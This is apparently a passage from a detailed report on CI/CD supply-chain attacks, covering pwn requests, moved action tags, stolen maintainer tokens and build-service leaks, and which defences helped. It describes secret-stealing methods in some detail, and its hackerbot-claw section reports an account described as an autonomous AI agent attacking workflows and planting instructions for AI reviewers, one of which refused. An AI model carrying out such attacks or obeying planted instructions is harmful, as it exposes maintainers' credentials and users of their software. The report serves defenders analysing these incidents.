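Nx was responsible for the line that allowed injection, and GitHub for the rule that let old copies of the workflow still run. GitHub Security Lab found two branches that still contained the flawed workflow after Nx had fixed the default branch.

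Nx has since moved to trusted publishing, but that alone might not have stopped this attack, because the altered script ran inside the publishing job and could have requested a short-lived credential there. Nx now also requires a person to approve each release with a second factor, which is probably more useful. It also began requiring approval for workflow runs from all outside contributors, but that would not have affected a `pull_request_target` run.

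Three months later an attacker got into PostHog, a product analytics company, in much the same way. According to ilert, an incident-management company, a `pull_request_target` workflow ran an outsider's code and leaked a bot's personal access token, a credential that works wherever the bot's account has access. The attacker used it to get more secrets, including the npm credentials, and malicious packages were on npm for about five hours on 24 November 2025. Makari found in *Shai Hulud Attacks Persist Through GitHub Actions Vulnerabilities* that the flaw had been in place for 74 days. GitHub had warned PostHog about the flaw, but nobody acted on the warning.

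### kubernetes-el: thirteen minutes

kubernetes-el is a package for managing Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, from the text editor Emacs. Its test workflow was open to a textbook pwn request, because it built the contributor's commit with `make` in a privileged job. Sharma (2026), in *kubernetes-el Compromised*, reconstructs the attack almost minute by minute.

At 04:17 UTC on 5 March 2026, a one-day-old account opened a pull request called "ci: add test". The first run failed because the attacker had indented a line of the Makefile with spaces instead of the tab that `make` requires. A corrected version at 04:26 searched the memory of the runner's worker process for secrets and uploaded what it found to a public website for testing web requests. By 04:30 the attacker was using the stolen GITHUB_TOKEN to deface the project's front page. Two minutes later the package's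 main file contained only a command to erase the user's computer, and by 04:47 most of the repository was gone. The token could write directly to the main branch, whereas Nx's branch protection had blocked such writes.

Sharma reports that the attacker took the project's secrets as well as the GITHUB_TOKEN. But the log shows an upload of only 350 bytes, enough for a few short credentials at most, and the attacker needed only the token for everything that followed.

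The damage went unreported for more than two and a half days, until Jonas Bernoulli, who maintains a collection of copies of Emacs packages called the Emacsmirror, discovered it on 7 March. sanityinc, who helps run MELPA, the archive from which many Emacs users install packages, wrote on Mastodon that the altered file would have failed MELPA's build step and so never reached its users. Sharma's warning that anyone who installed or updated the package after the change would have run the destructive command is therefore too broad. But the build step did not protect people who installed directly from the repository, and sanityinc added that an attacker could easily write a malicious package that did build.

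### hackerbot-claw: a handful of chosen targets

A week earlier, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw had attacked build workflows at Microsoft, the monitoring company Datadog and several open-source projects. Its profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 model. Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, calls it "autonomous or semi-autonomous", and outsiders can't tell which.

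According to *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), the account claimed to work from an index of 47 vulnerable patterns. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) warned that it was looking for privileged triggers, jobs that ran a fork's code, scripts that included unchecked text, and missing checks on who could start a job. It then tailored its attack to each project, with the following results.

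| Target | How the commands got in | Did they run? | Credential taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| awesome-go | Altered script, pwn request | Yes | GITHUB_TOKEN with write access |
| Trivy | Altered build component, pwn request | Yes | A bot's personal access token |
| Akri | Altered script, started by a comment | Yes | None reported |
| Datadog's datadog-iac-scanner | File name, started by a comment | Yes | GITHUB_TOKEN, apparently used to push a branch |
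| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | Branch name, started by a comment | Probably | None reported |
| RustPython | Branch name | In part | None reported |
| Ambient Code's platform | Instructions to an AI reviewer, which refused | No | None |

A stranger could start the jobs at Akri, Datadog and Microsoft by posting a comment such as `/format`. GitHub's default block on `pull_request_target` would not stop these attacks.

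Datadog Security Labs wrote that the campaign executed code in more than half of its targets, citing StepSecurity, the security firm that published Sharma's article. The article gives three different totals: code ran in at least four of seven targets, code ran in at least six, and five of seven were compromised. Sharma was updating the article while the attacks continued, which may explain some of the inconsistency. Cohen, writing on 3 March, confirmed only three of six cases.

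The totals also depend on what counts as success. At RustPython the shell began to execute the branch name, but the command failed because the attacker had encoded it incorrectly. If that case counts, the total is six of seven. If the attacker's program must have run, the total is five, or four without Microsoft, where the evidence is a pause of 2 minutes 38 seconds in a step that should take milliseconds. The attacker got a usable token in three cases. Only Trivy, a widely used vulnerability scanner, suffered serious damage, when the attacker took over its repository.

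The number of targets is also uncertain. Hamsen and colleagues at Datadog retrieved the account's history from GitHub and found 16 pull requests and activity in nine repositories. In one of the extra repositories, which also belonged to Datadog, the account only opened issues containing instructions for an AI tool. If all nine count as targets, the four confirmed cases are slightly less than half.

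### prt-scan: more than 500 attempts

On 11 March 2026 someone began sending pull requests titled "ci: update build configuration" from branches whose names started with "prt-scan". Security researcher Charlie Eriksen publicly identified the campaign on 2 April. Wiz's *Six Accounts, One Actor* traced it back through earlier waves, which came from accounts with closely related email addresses. The first wave had 10 pull requests, the next had 47, and the last had more than 475 in 26 hours, bringing the total to well over 500. By the last wave, the attacker was apparently using AI to adapt the malicious code to each project's programming language.

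SafeDep's *prt-scan* describes what the code did once a job ran it. The code first printed the environment variables and the GITHUB_TOKEN to the build log in compressed form, which defeats masking. It used the token to look up the names of the project's other secrets, then tried to add a workflow to the main branch that would print their values. It tried to give its own pull request whatever label the project used to approve test runs. Finally, it left a program running for ten minutes to catch credentials that later steps loaded, and to post them as comments on the pull request.

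SafeDep calls the added workflow the critical escalation, and warns that the labelling step defeats a safeguard many projects rely on. Wiz thinks both steps usually failed, because the stolen token rarely had write access. It also calls the labelling step circular, since the label is supposed to give the attacker a privileged job but applying it already requires one. Wiz is probably right about most repositories, but in the Nx attack, which involved an older repository, a token with write access was enough to start another workflow and take its secrets.

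Wiz analysed more than 450 attempts and found that fewer than 10% had succeeded. Most of the victims were hobby projects that exposed only a temporary GitHub credential. Others exposed AWS keys or tokens for Cloudflare or Netlify. In one job, the first step captured only the GitHub token, but minutes later the background program captured an AWS secret key as a test loaded it. It missed the matching access key ID, so the attacker could not have used the key without finding the ID elsewhere. The attacker also compromised 106 versions of two npm packages with the same maintainer.

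SafeDep reports that it saw 256 of the pull requests and that the projects merged none of them. It closely examined one compromise, that of obsidian-switcher-plus, a plug-in for the note-taking program Obsidian. The pull request changed the project's npm commands so that each ran the attacker's code before doing its normal work. The tests passed, and nothing in the result would have alerted the maintainer. The job had access to a GITHUB_TOKEN and a personal access token. Another GitHub user flagged the pull request as suspicious, and the maintainer closed it. SafeDep could not determine whether the attacker had already collected the tokens from the log.

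### Why the success rates differ

hackerbot-claw's reported success rate is more than five times prt-scan's, mainly because the attackers chose their targets differently. hackerbot-claw selected repositories that appeared to have a flaw, so its rate measures how often an apparently vulnerable workflow really was vulnerable. Nobody has published how many repositories it examined and rejected. prt-scan searched for workflows that used `pull_request_target`, many of which may only label or comment on pull requests and never run a contributor's code. It also often put its commands in files that the project's tools would not read, such as a Rust build file in a Python project.

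The units also differ, because reports on hackerbot-claw count repositories, regardless of how many attempts each one took, while Wiz counts attempts. Over 18 hours, hackerbot-claw opened six pull requests at awesome-go and the first four failed, so its success rate there was one in three when counted by attempts.

Wiz does not define success, but it counts jobs that exposed only a temporary token as successes. By that standard, prt-scan probably had dozens of victims, far more than hackerbot-claw. Its author understood GitHub's permissions poorly, but an attacker who can send hundreds of pull requests in a day can reach many victims even if most attempts fail.

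### Which safeguards worked

Wiz names several prominent projects that blocked prt-scan, including the error-tracking service Sentry and the Linux distribution NixOS. It credits approval requirements for first-time contributors, workflows that only certain people can start, and workflows that start only when particular files change, but it does not say which project used which defense.

Approval probably doesn't deserve the credit Wiz gives it, because GitHub's standard approval could only have held back ordinary `pull_request` runs, which had no access to secrets. Wiz may mean gates that the projects had set up separately, such as an environment that releases its secrets only after a reviewer approves. If so, Wiz should specify this in its advice, because a maintainer who only turned on GitHub's approval setting would still be exposed.

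Automatic review of pull requests was often accurate but too late, because a workflow can start before any reviewer finishes reading. SafeDep found that three AI review tools consistently flagged the prt-scan pull requests, while another bot approved one and a fifth tool found no problems. At Datadog, hackerbot-claw's first command ran 17 seconds after its pull request opened, and Datadog's AI review system raised the alarm 16 seconds after that. The command failed, but the attacker tried again 18 minutes later and succeeded within 15 seconds. Datadog merged a fix about 11 hours after the first attempt.

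Datadog limited the damage with organisation-wide rules that required a pull request for any change to the main branch, restricted who could change release tags, and prevented workflows from creating or approving pull requests. The attacker managed only to push a harmless commit to a new branch. Datadog's later account shows that these rules worked, although Sharma had written that the AI reviewer's refusal at Ambient Code was the only defence that did.

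Sharma also argues that restricting outgoing connections would have stopped hackerbot-claw, whose attacks depended on contacting one outside domain. StepSecurity sells a product that does this, but the argument is sound for awesome-go and kubernetes-el, which both leaked their tokens to outside servers. Restricting connections does not work against prt-scan, which sent everything out through GitHub's own logs and comments, because the job has to be able to reach GitHub.

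### Attacks that nobody noticed

These reports are reliable about how the attacks worked, because anyone can read a public repository's workflow files, pull requests and build logs. Several firms examined hackerbot-claw separately, and Nx reproduced the attack on its own repository. The reports are less reliable about who took a credential and when. Sharma attributed the theft of Trivy's token to a pull request from hackerbot-claw on 28 February. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* then found that a throwaway account had probably stolen it a day earlier, after trying a similar attack on a test repository in January. The first reports had missed this account, which GitHub had since deleted.

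These reports are even less useful for estimating how often such thefts happen, because almost all of the attackers were conspicuous. The kubernetes-el attacker destroyed the repository, and the attack still went unreported for days. hackerbot-claw signed its work with robot and lobster emoji. prt-scan sent hundreds of pull requests with the same title, yet it ran for three weeks before anyone identified it publicly. Nx discovered the theft of its npm token only because the thief used it to publish malware. If the thief had used it for something less noticeable, the main trace would have been a deleted workflow run in Nx's audit log, which the team did not connect with an attack until it investigated.

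StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* describes a group that used stolen GitHub accounts to push a script directly to projects' default branches. The group collected the secrets when the workflows ran, then quickly reverted the changes to stay hidden.

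## Incident reports: altered build tools and stolen developer accounts

A project that never runs code from strangers' pull requests can still run an attacker's code, because its jobs download tools that other people maintain and attackers can alter. An attacker who has stolen a maintainer's token doesn't need a pull request, because the token gives them much of the maintainer's access on GitHub. Attackers have reached thousands of projects in these two ways, including some that had followed GitHub's advice about outside contributors.

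### Codecov: one line in an upload script

Codecov sells a service that measures how much of a program's code its tests run. After running the tests, a customer's job downloaded Codecov's Bash Uploader, a shell script, and ran it to upload the results. Jobs normally downloaded the current copy each time, so anyone who could change that file could run commands on the customers' runners.

Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021) explains how an attacker was able to change the uploader. The company published a Docker image, a package containing a program and everything it needs to run, for customers who wanted to host the service themselves. Docker builds an image as a stack of layers, each recording changes to the one below. If a build copies a key into one layer and deletes it in the next, the key disappears from the finished image's files, but anyone who downloads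 the image can unpack the earlier layer and read it. An intermediate layer of Codecov's image contained a key to a Google Cloud Storage account, which the attacker extracted and used to replace the uploader.

The replacement had one extra line, which sent the address of the customer's code repository and every environment variable to the attacker's server. One line was enough because of how operating systems pass these variables on. When one program starts another, the new program normally receives a copy of all the first program's variables. The shell that ran the job's step therefore gave the uploader everything it had, including variables the uploader had no use for. A standard command, `env`, prints the whole list. In a job that also publishes to npm, the output might include these lines:

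```
CI=true
HOME=/home/runner
NPM_TOKEN=example-token
PATH=/usr/local/bin:/usr/bin
```

The attacker didn't have to obtain administrator rights, search the disk, or know that this customer had a variable called `NPM_TOKEN`. Codecov later told customers to assess their losses the same way, by running `env` in the affected step and considering how sensitive each variable was.

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which oversees Kubernetes and related software, keeps a catalogue of such attacks. Its entry, *Compromise of Codecov Bash Uploader tool*, describes the possible loss more broadly than Codecov does, as any credential that passed through the runner. Codecov's narrower account is probably closer to the truth, because a password that the job read from a file, or that the workflow gave only to another step, would not have been in the list of environment variables that the altered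 script sent out. However, customers whose build service put all of a project's secrets into the environment of every job could still have lost all of them.

According to CNCF, the alterations began on 31 January 2021. Codecov learned of them 60 days later, on 1 April, from a customer who had computed a hash of the downloaded script. A hash is a short value calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if the contents do. The customer's hash did not match the one Codecov published on GitHub, because the attacker had changed the script in cloud storage but not the published hash. Any customer could have made the same check during those two months, but Codecov admits that it had not properly documented how.

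Codecov removed the line and announced the attack on 15 April, two weeks after discovering it. Until then, most customers went on using credentials that the attacker might already have. The company says it spent those two weeks investigating and coordinating with law enforcement. It began telling affected customers which of their variables might have leaked on 29 April.

Some Codecov customers then reported what the attack had exposed. Rapid7, a security company, disclosed in May 2021 that an intruder had accessed a small part of its source code, which contained internal credentials and some data about its clients' alerts. Rapid7 had used the uploader on only one build server. HashiCorp, which makes the infrastructure tool Terraform, found that the attack had exposed the private key it used to sign its downloads. It replaced the key and reported no sign of misuse. With the exposed key, an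 attacker could have made altered HashiCorp software look genuine, even to users who had no connection with Codecov.

### tj-actions/changed-files: the same tag, different code

A GitHub action exposes its users in much the same way as the Codecov script, though a workflow file makes it look as if the user has chosen a fixed version. A typical workflow names the action and a version:

```yaml
uses: tj-actions/changed-files@v45
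```

The part after the @ sign is a tag, a label that points to one commit in the action's repository. Whenever a job needs the action, GitHub downloads the commit the tag points to at that moment. Maintainers often move a tag like `v45` to each new minor release so that users get fixes without editing their workflows. But anyone with write access to the action's repository can also move the tag, unless the owners have locked it.

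On 14 March 2025, the attacker moved nearly all of the tags in tj-actions/changed-files to a single malicious commit. A project that had stayed on a two-year-old version for stability now ran the same code as one on the latest version. Neither project's own files had changed, so the owners had nothing to review.

This code read the worker process's memory, not just environment variables as in the Codecov attack, so it got secrets that the workflow had given only to other steps. It encoded them in Base64 twice, which defeated GitHub's masking, and printed them to the build log. The attacker needed no server to receive the secrets, because they could open the logs of public repositories and decode the text. Until the owners deleted the logs, anyone else who had read about the attack could do the same.

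The estimate of 23,000 affected repositories counts projects that used the action, many of which ran no job during the attack. Endor Labs, a security firm, examined public repositories and found 218 that had printed secrets. Most of the secrets were short-lived GITHUB_TOKENs. Serious losses were probably far fewer than 23,000, though Endor Labs could not examine private repositories.

### From SpotBugs to reviewdog to tj-actions

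It took several weeks to find out how the attacker had gained control of tj-actions/changed-files. Investigators first traced the attack to reviewdog, a project whose tools post automated comments on code. An attacker had moved the `v1` tag of its action reviewdog/action-setup for about two hours on 11 March. The maintainers suspected their practice of automatically giving regular contributors write access, since more than 100 people could have moved the tag. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks then traced the attack further back, to SpotBugs, a tool that looks for bugs in Java programs.

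In December 2024, an outside attacker sent a pull request to one of SpotBugs' repositories, where a `pull_request_target` workflow ran the submitted code. This ordinary pwn request captured a maintainer's personal access token. Three months later, on 11 March 2025, the attacker used the token to give another account write access to SpotBugs' main repository. That account pushed a workflow that leaked the repository's secrets, including a token belonging to someone who also had write access to reviewdog.

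The attacker used this second token to move reviewdog's tag to altered code. One of the projects that then ran this code was tj-actions/changed-files, because its workflow used tj-actions/eslint-changed-files, which used reviewdog's action. The job held a bot's personal access token with write access to changed-files, which the attacker needed to move its tags three days later.

The attacker seems to have targeted only the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase at first. The researchers found that the attacker had prepared an attack on Coinbase's agentkit project before moving the tags for everyone. Coinbase said that the attack had done no damage.

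The attacker never had to break a runner's isolation. SpotBugs had made the mistake GitHub warns about, and both SpotBugs and tj-actions had put a personal access token in a job that ran other people's code. If either project had limited its token to the one repository and task that needed it, the attacker would have needed another way to continue the attack. The maintainers of changed-files would also have had to look inside an action they used to learn that they depended on reviewdog.

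### Trivy: a security scanner that collected credentials

Trivy, the vulnerability scanner whose bot token was stolen through a pull request at the end of February 2026, suffered a worse attack three weeks later. Its maker, Aqua Security, had replaced its credentials after the first attack, but not all at once. Aqua says the attacker could have used a still-valid credential to read the new ones as they were created.

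On 19 March 2026, a group calling itself TeamPCP published a malicious release of Trivy. The group also moved 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, which runs the scanner in GitHub workflows, and all seven tags of setup-trivy, which installs it. In March, GitHub cited trivy-action, tj-actions/changed-files and Nx as evidence that attackers were targeting build automation as well as the software it produces.

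A scanner is a particularly good place to hide such code. Companies run it on every build, often in a job that also holds the credentials for publishing the program after the scan. The altered action collected credentials and then ran the usual scan, so the job's results looked normal.

Within days, the stolen credentials led to further attacks. On 24 March, malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library for calling AI models from different companies, appeared on PyPI. LiteLLM's maintainers traced the theft of their publishing credentials to Trivy, which they had used in their security checks. Attackers also moved the tags of a scanning action made by Checkmarx, another security company. CERT-EU, which handles security incidents for EU institutions, also traced a breach of the European Commission's Amazon cloud account to the Trivy compromise.

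Some of the credentials stayed in circulation much longer. McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Gheist*, report that when Wiz investigated a campaign involving stolen GitHub tokens in the autumn, it traced some of them to the Trivy attack, which had exposed them in March. Their owners had evidently not revoked them in half a year, perhaps because they didn't know that the scanner had run in one of their jobs during the attack.

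### Workflows planted in a maintainer's name

In October 2026, researchers were tracking two campaigns in which the attackers already had developers' GitHub tokens. In both, the attackers added a workflow to every repository a token could write to and collected the secrets that GitHub passed to those workflows.

The older campaign, GhostAction, stole 3,325 secrets from 817 repositories in September 2025. The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026) describes its return. GitGuardian, a firm that searches for leaked credentials, found its credential-stealing workflow in 772 public repositories in September 2026. On 8 October, the attacker used the account of Takashi Kitao, who wrote the game engine pyxel, to push the workflow to 27 more. Eight hours later, they used Henry Wu's account to push it to 318 repositories in 16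 minutes.

The attacker labeled the workflow a security audit. GitHub gives a job only the secrets its workflow refers to, so the attacker first read each repository's existing workflows to learn the names of its secrets, then included those names in the new workflow. The workflow also searched the repository's files and entire history for keys to cloud and AI services, so it could find a key that a developer had committed by mistake and later deleted.

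Wu was the original author of athenadriver, a database tool owned by Uber, and could still write to its repository. Poireault (2026), in *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos*, adds that the attacker reached repositories that had been inactive for a decade, which suggests that a program was going through every repository the account could access. The security firm Socket counted more than 500 accounts and tens of thousands of repositories that received the workflow from 7 October onwards. No one has published how many of those repositories leaked a secret.

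Socket did confirm that the workflow had run in some of them. By 9 October the company had seen no malicious releases on PyPI or crates.io, the Rust package registry. This was weak reassurance so early in the campaign, because the thief in the Nx attack had waited two days before publishing anything.

Gheist, the campaign that McCarthy and Ramati tracked from 15 September, used a similar workflow but did not use the attacker's servers. For each repository, a program created a branch and committed a small workflow to it. The workflow requested all the repository's secrets from GitHub at once and printed them to the log, encoded so that masking did not hide them. The program then downloaded the log through GitHub's interface and deleted the run seconds later. McCarthy and Ramati recovered more than 13,500 of these branches, created from more than 850 accounts.

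Other criminals also used the stolen accounts. On 6 October, someone used 391 accounts to rename about 1,461 repositories so that they appeared to offer pirated software. The renaming erased 610 of Gheist's branches, and 166 of the accounts did not otherwise appear in the campaign. Deleting one campaign's workflow therefore does not resolve the theft, because other attackers may also have the token used to add it.

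### wfx-loot: 61,764 repositories probed

The campaign that began on 10 November 2026 involved many more accounts. The security company Aikido named it wfx-loot, after the attacker's labels. According to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*, Aikido counted 4,837 stolen accounts, which had opened pull requests in 61,764 repositories. It also found that the stealer had run in at least 1,835 repositories, up from an earlier count of 1,806 reported in The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026).

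The pull requests themselves were harmless. They proposed notes on a "dependency audit" from a new branch in the same repository. By creating that branch, the attacker learned that the token had write access. The attacker then committed a script of about 1,500 lines to some of the repositories. After the script ran, the attacker undid the commit and deleted the run and its logs, often within a minute. GitHub numbers a workflow's runs in order, so the main trace left was a gap in the numbering.

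The stealer ran in about 3% of the repositories that received a probe, but the other 97% were not necessarily protected. The Hacker News reports that in most of them the attacker pushed nothing further, or the repository's settings or the account's permissions kept the stealer from running. A success rate would be better based on the number of repositories that received malicious commits. SafeDep counted 8,093 of these over about 40 hours, but Aikido had stopped searching earlier, so dividing one firm's figure by the other's would give a misleading rate. Both firms could see only public repositories, so the true totals are probably higher. *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) notes that the script had settings for private ones.

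In 7,309 of SafeDep's 8,093 repositories, the attacker added the script to an existing workflow. In another 771, they attached it to npm's installation step, where it could also run on a developer's computer. StepSecurity found copies in shell scripts that the projects' jobs already called, such as `update.sh`. The workflow files in those repositories had not changed, so a maintainer who checked only the workflows would have missed the attack.

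The stealer also tried to keep its access after the owners had replaced their secrets. In Amazon's cloud, it created new long-lived keys and changed rules so that any account could use a role previously limited to the owner's account. In Microsoft's cloud, it added a rule to trust workflows in the compromised repository. As Zorz explains, such a workflow could sign in even after the owner had replaced every token. The OIDC credentials are still short-lived, but the added rule lets these workflows keep getting new ones.

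One stolen account could expose repositories belonging to several owners. Aikido found that 10,431 of the probes went to repositories that the account holder did not own but could write to as a collaborator or organisation member. Nobody has explained how the attacker got most of the tokens. Developers had authorised an app from the hosting company Fly.io to act for them, and StepSecurity traced 173 probes to tokens that GitHub had issued to that app. It found no evidence that anyone had broken into Fly.io itself.

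Many victims were not watching closely. About 90% of the probes were still open two days after the campaign began. In more than 100 repositories, the wfx-loot attacker put the stealer inside a workflow that GhostAction had planted earlier and nobody had removed.

### Why rules about outsiders don't stop a member's token

StepSecurity points out that the wfx-loot attacker exploited no bug in GitHub Actions and used valid tokens as a developer would. Suppose the maintainers of a small library have followed all the advice about outside contributors. They have removed `pull_request_target`, made the GITHUB_TOKEN read-only and required approval for every outside contributor. They have stored the npm publishing token so that only the release job requests it. An attacker then steals one maintainer's personal access token.

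The attacker creates a branch and commits a new workflow that runs on a push and references the publishing token. Because the push comes from an account with write access, GitHub starts the job and makes the secret available to it. The approval rule doesn't apply because the push did not come from a fork. Keeping the publishing token out of the test jobs doesn't help, because the attacker has added a new job that uses it. Restricting the GITHUB_TOKEN doesn't help either, because its permissions are separate from access to other secrets. Gheist's workflow gave its GITHUB_TOKEN no permissions and still received the other secrets.

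SafeDep recommends two-factor authentication to the victims. This makes it harder to log in as the maintainer, but GitHub doesn't require a second factor each time a program uses an existing token. GitHub's workflow execution protections help only if the stolen account isn't allowed to start workflows.

Requiring review before anything reaches the main branch is more useful, but it leaves other branches open. The attackers behind Nx and Gheist both ran their code on a new branch. The maintainers could instead keep the publishing token in an environment that releases it only to jobs on the main branch. Gheist requested the secrets of every environment it could find, and this rule would have blocked its branches. The rule would not have stopped wfx-loot when the attacker could commit to the main branch. In that case, the environment would also need a reviewer other than the person whose token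 the attacker had stolen.

McCarthy and Ramati found that pushing Gheist's branches also started some companies' own workflows, which then used OIDC to get access to Amazon's cloud. The companies' rules evidently checked the repository but not the branch. This helps investigators, because Amazon's records include the name of the attacker's branch even after the attacker has deleted the run from GitHub.

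### Which defence addresses which attack

GitHub and others have responded to these attacks mainly with pinning, lockfiles and automatic holds on suspicious runs. The table gives estimates of whether each defense would have prevented the theft if the victim had been using it.

| How the attacker got in | Pinning | Lockfile | Automatic hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codecov: altered script, downloaded during the job | No | No | Probably not |
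| tj-actions/changed-files: moved tags | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| reviewdog: moved tag, used inside another action | Only if the other action had pinned it | Yes | Probably not |
| Trivy: moved tags of trivy-action | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Trivy: malicious release of the program | No | No | Probably not |
| Gheist: new workflow on a new branch | No | No | Yes in public repositories, no in private ones |
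| GhostAction and wfx-loot: workflow or script from a member's account | No | No | Not in the public repositories where the code ran |

Pinning and lockfiles control which version of a third-party action a job runs, so they help against altered tools but not against an attacker who can add commands to the project's own workflow. Gheist's workflow had nothing to pin because it used only shell commands and no actions.

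#### Pinning

To pin an action, the workflow's author replaces the tag with the full hash of a commit:

```yaml
uses: tj-actions/changed-files@<full commit hash>
```

Git calculates a commit's hash from its contents and history, so an attacker cannot make the hash point to other code. A project that had pinned changed-files to a hash before 14 March 2025 kept running the old, harmless commit while the tags pointed to the malicious one.

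The protection depends on when the project updates the hash. CNCF advises projects to update pinned actions regularly, since old versions may have security flaws, and to let a tool such as Dependabot or Renovate propose the changes. But if the tool proposes an update during an attack, a maintainer who accepts it pins the malicious commit. GitHub reduced this risk in July 2026 by making Dependabot wait until a release is three days old before proposing it, except for security updates.

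A three-day delay before running new versions would have been enough to avoid the malicious tj-actions and Trivy tags, which lasted about a day or less, but not an attack that stayed hidden as long as Codecov's. The delay also works only if someone else runs the new version sooner and notices the problem.

Pinning an action fixes its own files but not what it downloads while it runs. Codecov's customers could use the uploader through a GitHub action, which Codecov lists among the affected products. A customer who had pinned that action would still have run the altered script, because the action fetched the script from Codecov's storage. The customer who discovered the attack did so by comparing the downloaded file with a known hash. Codecov later replaced the script with a signed program that customers can check in the same way, and set up alerts for any change to the stored uploader.

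#### Lockfiles

An action can use other actions, and a workflow's author cannot pin those from the workflow file. Pinning eslint-changed-files to a hash would not have stopped the changed-files maintainers from running reviewdog's altered code, because the pinned action referred to reviewdog's action by tag.

GitHub (2026) made lockfiles generally available on 28 October 2026 to solve this. A command-line tool records the exact commit of every action a workflow uses, including actions inside other actions, in a file called `actions.lock`. The workflow can keep readable tags such as `v45`, but GitHub runs the recorded commits even if the tags have moved. Once a workflow uses the lockfile, the file must list all of its actions. Owners can convert one workflow at a time, and administrators can require lockfiles across an organisation. Dependabot updates the file when it proposes a new version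 of an action.

A lockfile from before 11 March 2025 would have made the changed-files job run reviewdog's harmless commit, protecting the bot's token from that attack. Using a lockfile is a better fix than asking the maintainers of every action to pin their dependencies, because the maintainers of the project at risk can do it themselves.

GitHub warns that a lockfile does not determine whether an action is safe, and tells owners to review their dependencies before locking them. Few maintainers of small projects will read the code of every nested action. Most will lock whatever they use today, which protects them from later changes but not from code that is already malicious. Like pinning, a lockfile does not cover programs that an action downloads during the job. An attacker with a member's token can also edit the lockfile in the same commit as the workflow, unless someone else must approve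 the change.

#### Automatic holds

In July 2026, GitHub began automatically holding suspicious runs for approval to counter attackers with stolen accounts. Owners do not have to configure this protection (GitHub, 2026), so it also covers the neglected public repositories that the October campaigns reached.

Gheist provided the first good evidence of how well the holds work. McCarthy and Ramati found all of its runs in public repositories still waiting for approval, so the workflow had never executed there. In private repositories, where GitHub doesn't apply the hold, company logs showed the same workflow running to completion. At some of these companies, someone used cloud credentials a few hours later to list the contents of a secrets store. *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (Zorz, 2026) notes that Wiz does not say how the attacker got those credentials,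 so the workflow may not have been the source.

GitHub still missed many malicious runs in the later campaigns. GhostAction's workflow ran in public repositories in October, and the wfx-loot stealer ran in at least 1,835 public repositories in November, more than three months after GitHub introduced the hold. GitHub may have stopped other runs that nobody has counted.

Outsiders can't easily determine the reason because GitHub keeps its detection signals secret. A small new workflow on a strangely named branch may be easier to recognise than a script added to a workflow that has run for years. That would explain the difference between Gheist and most of the wfx-loot cases, but not GhostAction, which added a new file under names that researchers had been publishing for some time.

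Approval requires a logged-in browser session, which a thief may have stolen along with an access token. McCarthy and Ramati traced some of Gheist's credentials to infostealers, malicious programs that copy passwords and other data from a victim's computer. These programs often copy browser sessions too, and a thief with a working session could approve the run as the victim.

An honest maintainer may also approve it, because the commit appears under a colleague's name with a message such as "ci: refresh build cache". TechRepublic advises reviewers to check who started the run, what changed in the workflow files and which permissions the run requests, and to refer unclear cases to someone else. A maintainer who works alone has nobody to refer them to, and the suspicious commit will carry their own name.

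## Incident reports: leaks at the build services themselves

Maintainers who keep outsiders' code away from every secret, lock their third-party actions and protect their own accounts can still lose their secrets, because the build service stores copies of them. In December 2022 an intruder copied customers' secrets from CircleCI without running anything in a customer's build. At Travis CI in 2021 and AWS CodeBuild, Amazon's build service, in 2025, outsiders' pull requests could reach credentials because the rule meant to prevent this at each service had failed.

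### CircleCI: one laptop and the customers' secrets

On 16 December 2022, malware infected a CircleCI engineer's laptop, and the company's antivirus software missed it. According to CircleCI's incident report, the malware stole a session cookie, which the browser stores after a successful login and sends with each later request. The engineer had already logged in with a second factor, so the attacker could use the cookie to impersonate the engineer from another computer without passing that check.

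The engineer's duties included generating access tokens for CircleCI's production systems, so the attacker could get into those too. The attacker explored them on 19 December and copied data from some of the databases on 22 December, including customers' environment variables, tokens and keys. CircleCI had encrypted all of this data, but the attacker also extracted encryption keys from a running process. The company says this "potentially" gave the attacker access to the data, and it told customers to assume that the attacker had their secrets.

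On 29 December 2022, a customer reported suspicious activity involving a GitHub OAuth token, which a customer grants to CircleCI so that it can act on the customer's repositories. CircleCI confirmed the next day that an intruder had the token, and on 31 December it began replacing all its customers' GitHub tokens, which took a week. Only customers could issue new cloud keys and publishing passwords, so on 4 January 2023 CircleCI asked all customers to replace every secret they had stored with it. It had cut off the compromised engineer's account only that morning, California time, six days after the customer's report, though it found no trace of the intruder in its production systems after 22 December.

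Replacing the secrets was a lot of work. *CircleCI's unnoticed holiday security breach* (Gergely, 2023) describes a company that shut down all its pipelines to do it, then spent a few days building its first way to replace secrets routinely. The British Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2023-01-05* (2023) gives a repair time of 673 hours, or four weeks, for the secrets behind applications on its cloud platform. The ministry may have replaced the most dangerous ones much sooner.

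Replacing the secrets also didn't undo anything the attacker might already have done with the old ones. The security firm Mitiga, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, advised customers to search every connected service for signs of intrusion. CircleCI told customers in its first email to check their logs from 21 December, but in its later report it moved the start date back to 16 December as a precaution.

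By the time of that report, fewer than five customers had told CircleCI that someone had used the stolen secrets to enter other systems. The actual number could be higher, because customers could only report intrusions they had noticed, and CircleCI acknowledged that it could not see what happened in their cloud accounts.

The CircleCI breach did not involve untrusted build code. It is evidence about the risk of storing secrets, not about how well CircleCI isolates builds from one another. Customers who gave their publishing token only to a release job were as exposed as those who gave it to every test.

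### Why encryption at rest did not help

Encryption at rest, which means encrypting data before writing it to disk, protects against someone who steals a disk or a backup but not the key. But a build service has to give each job the actual password, so one of its programs must hold the key in memory to decrypt the stored copy. An attacker with enough access to the production systems can take the key from there, much as the altered tj-actions code took secrets from a runner's memory.

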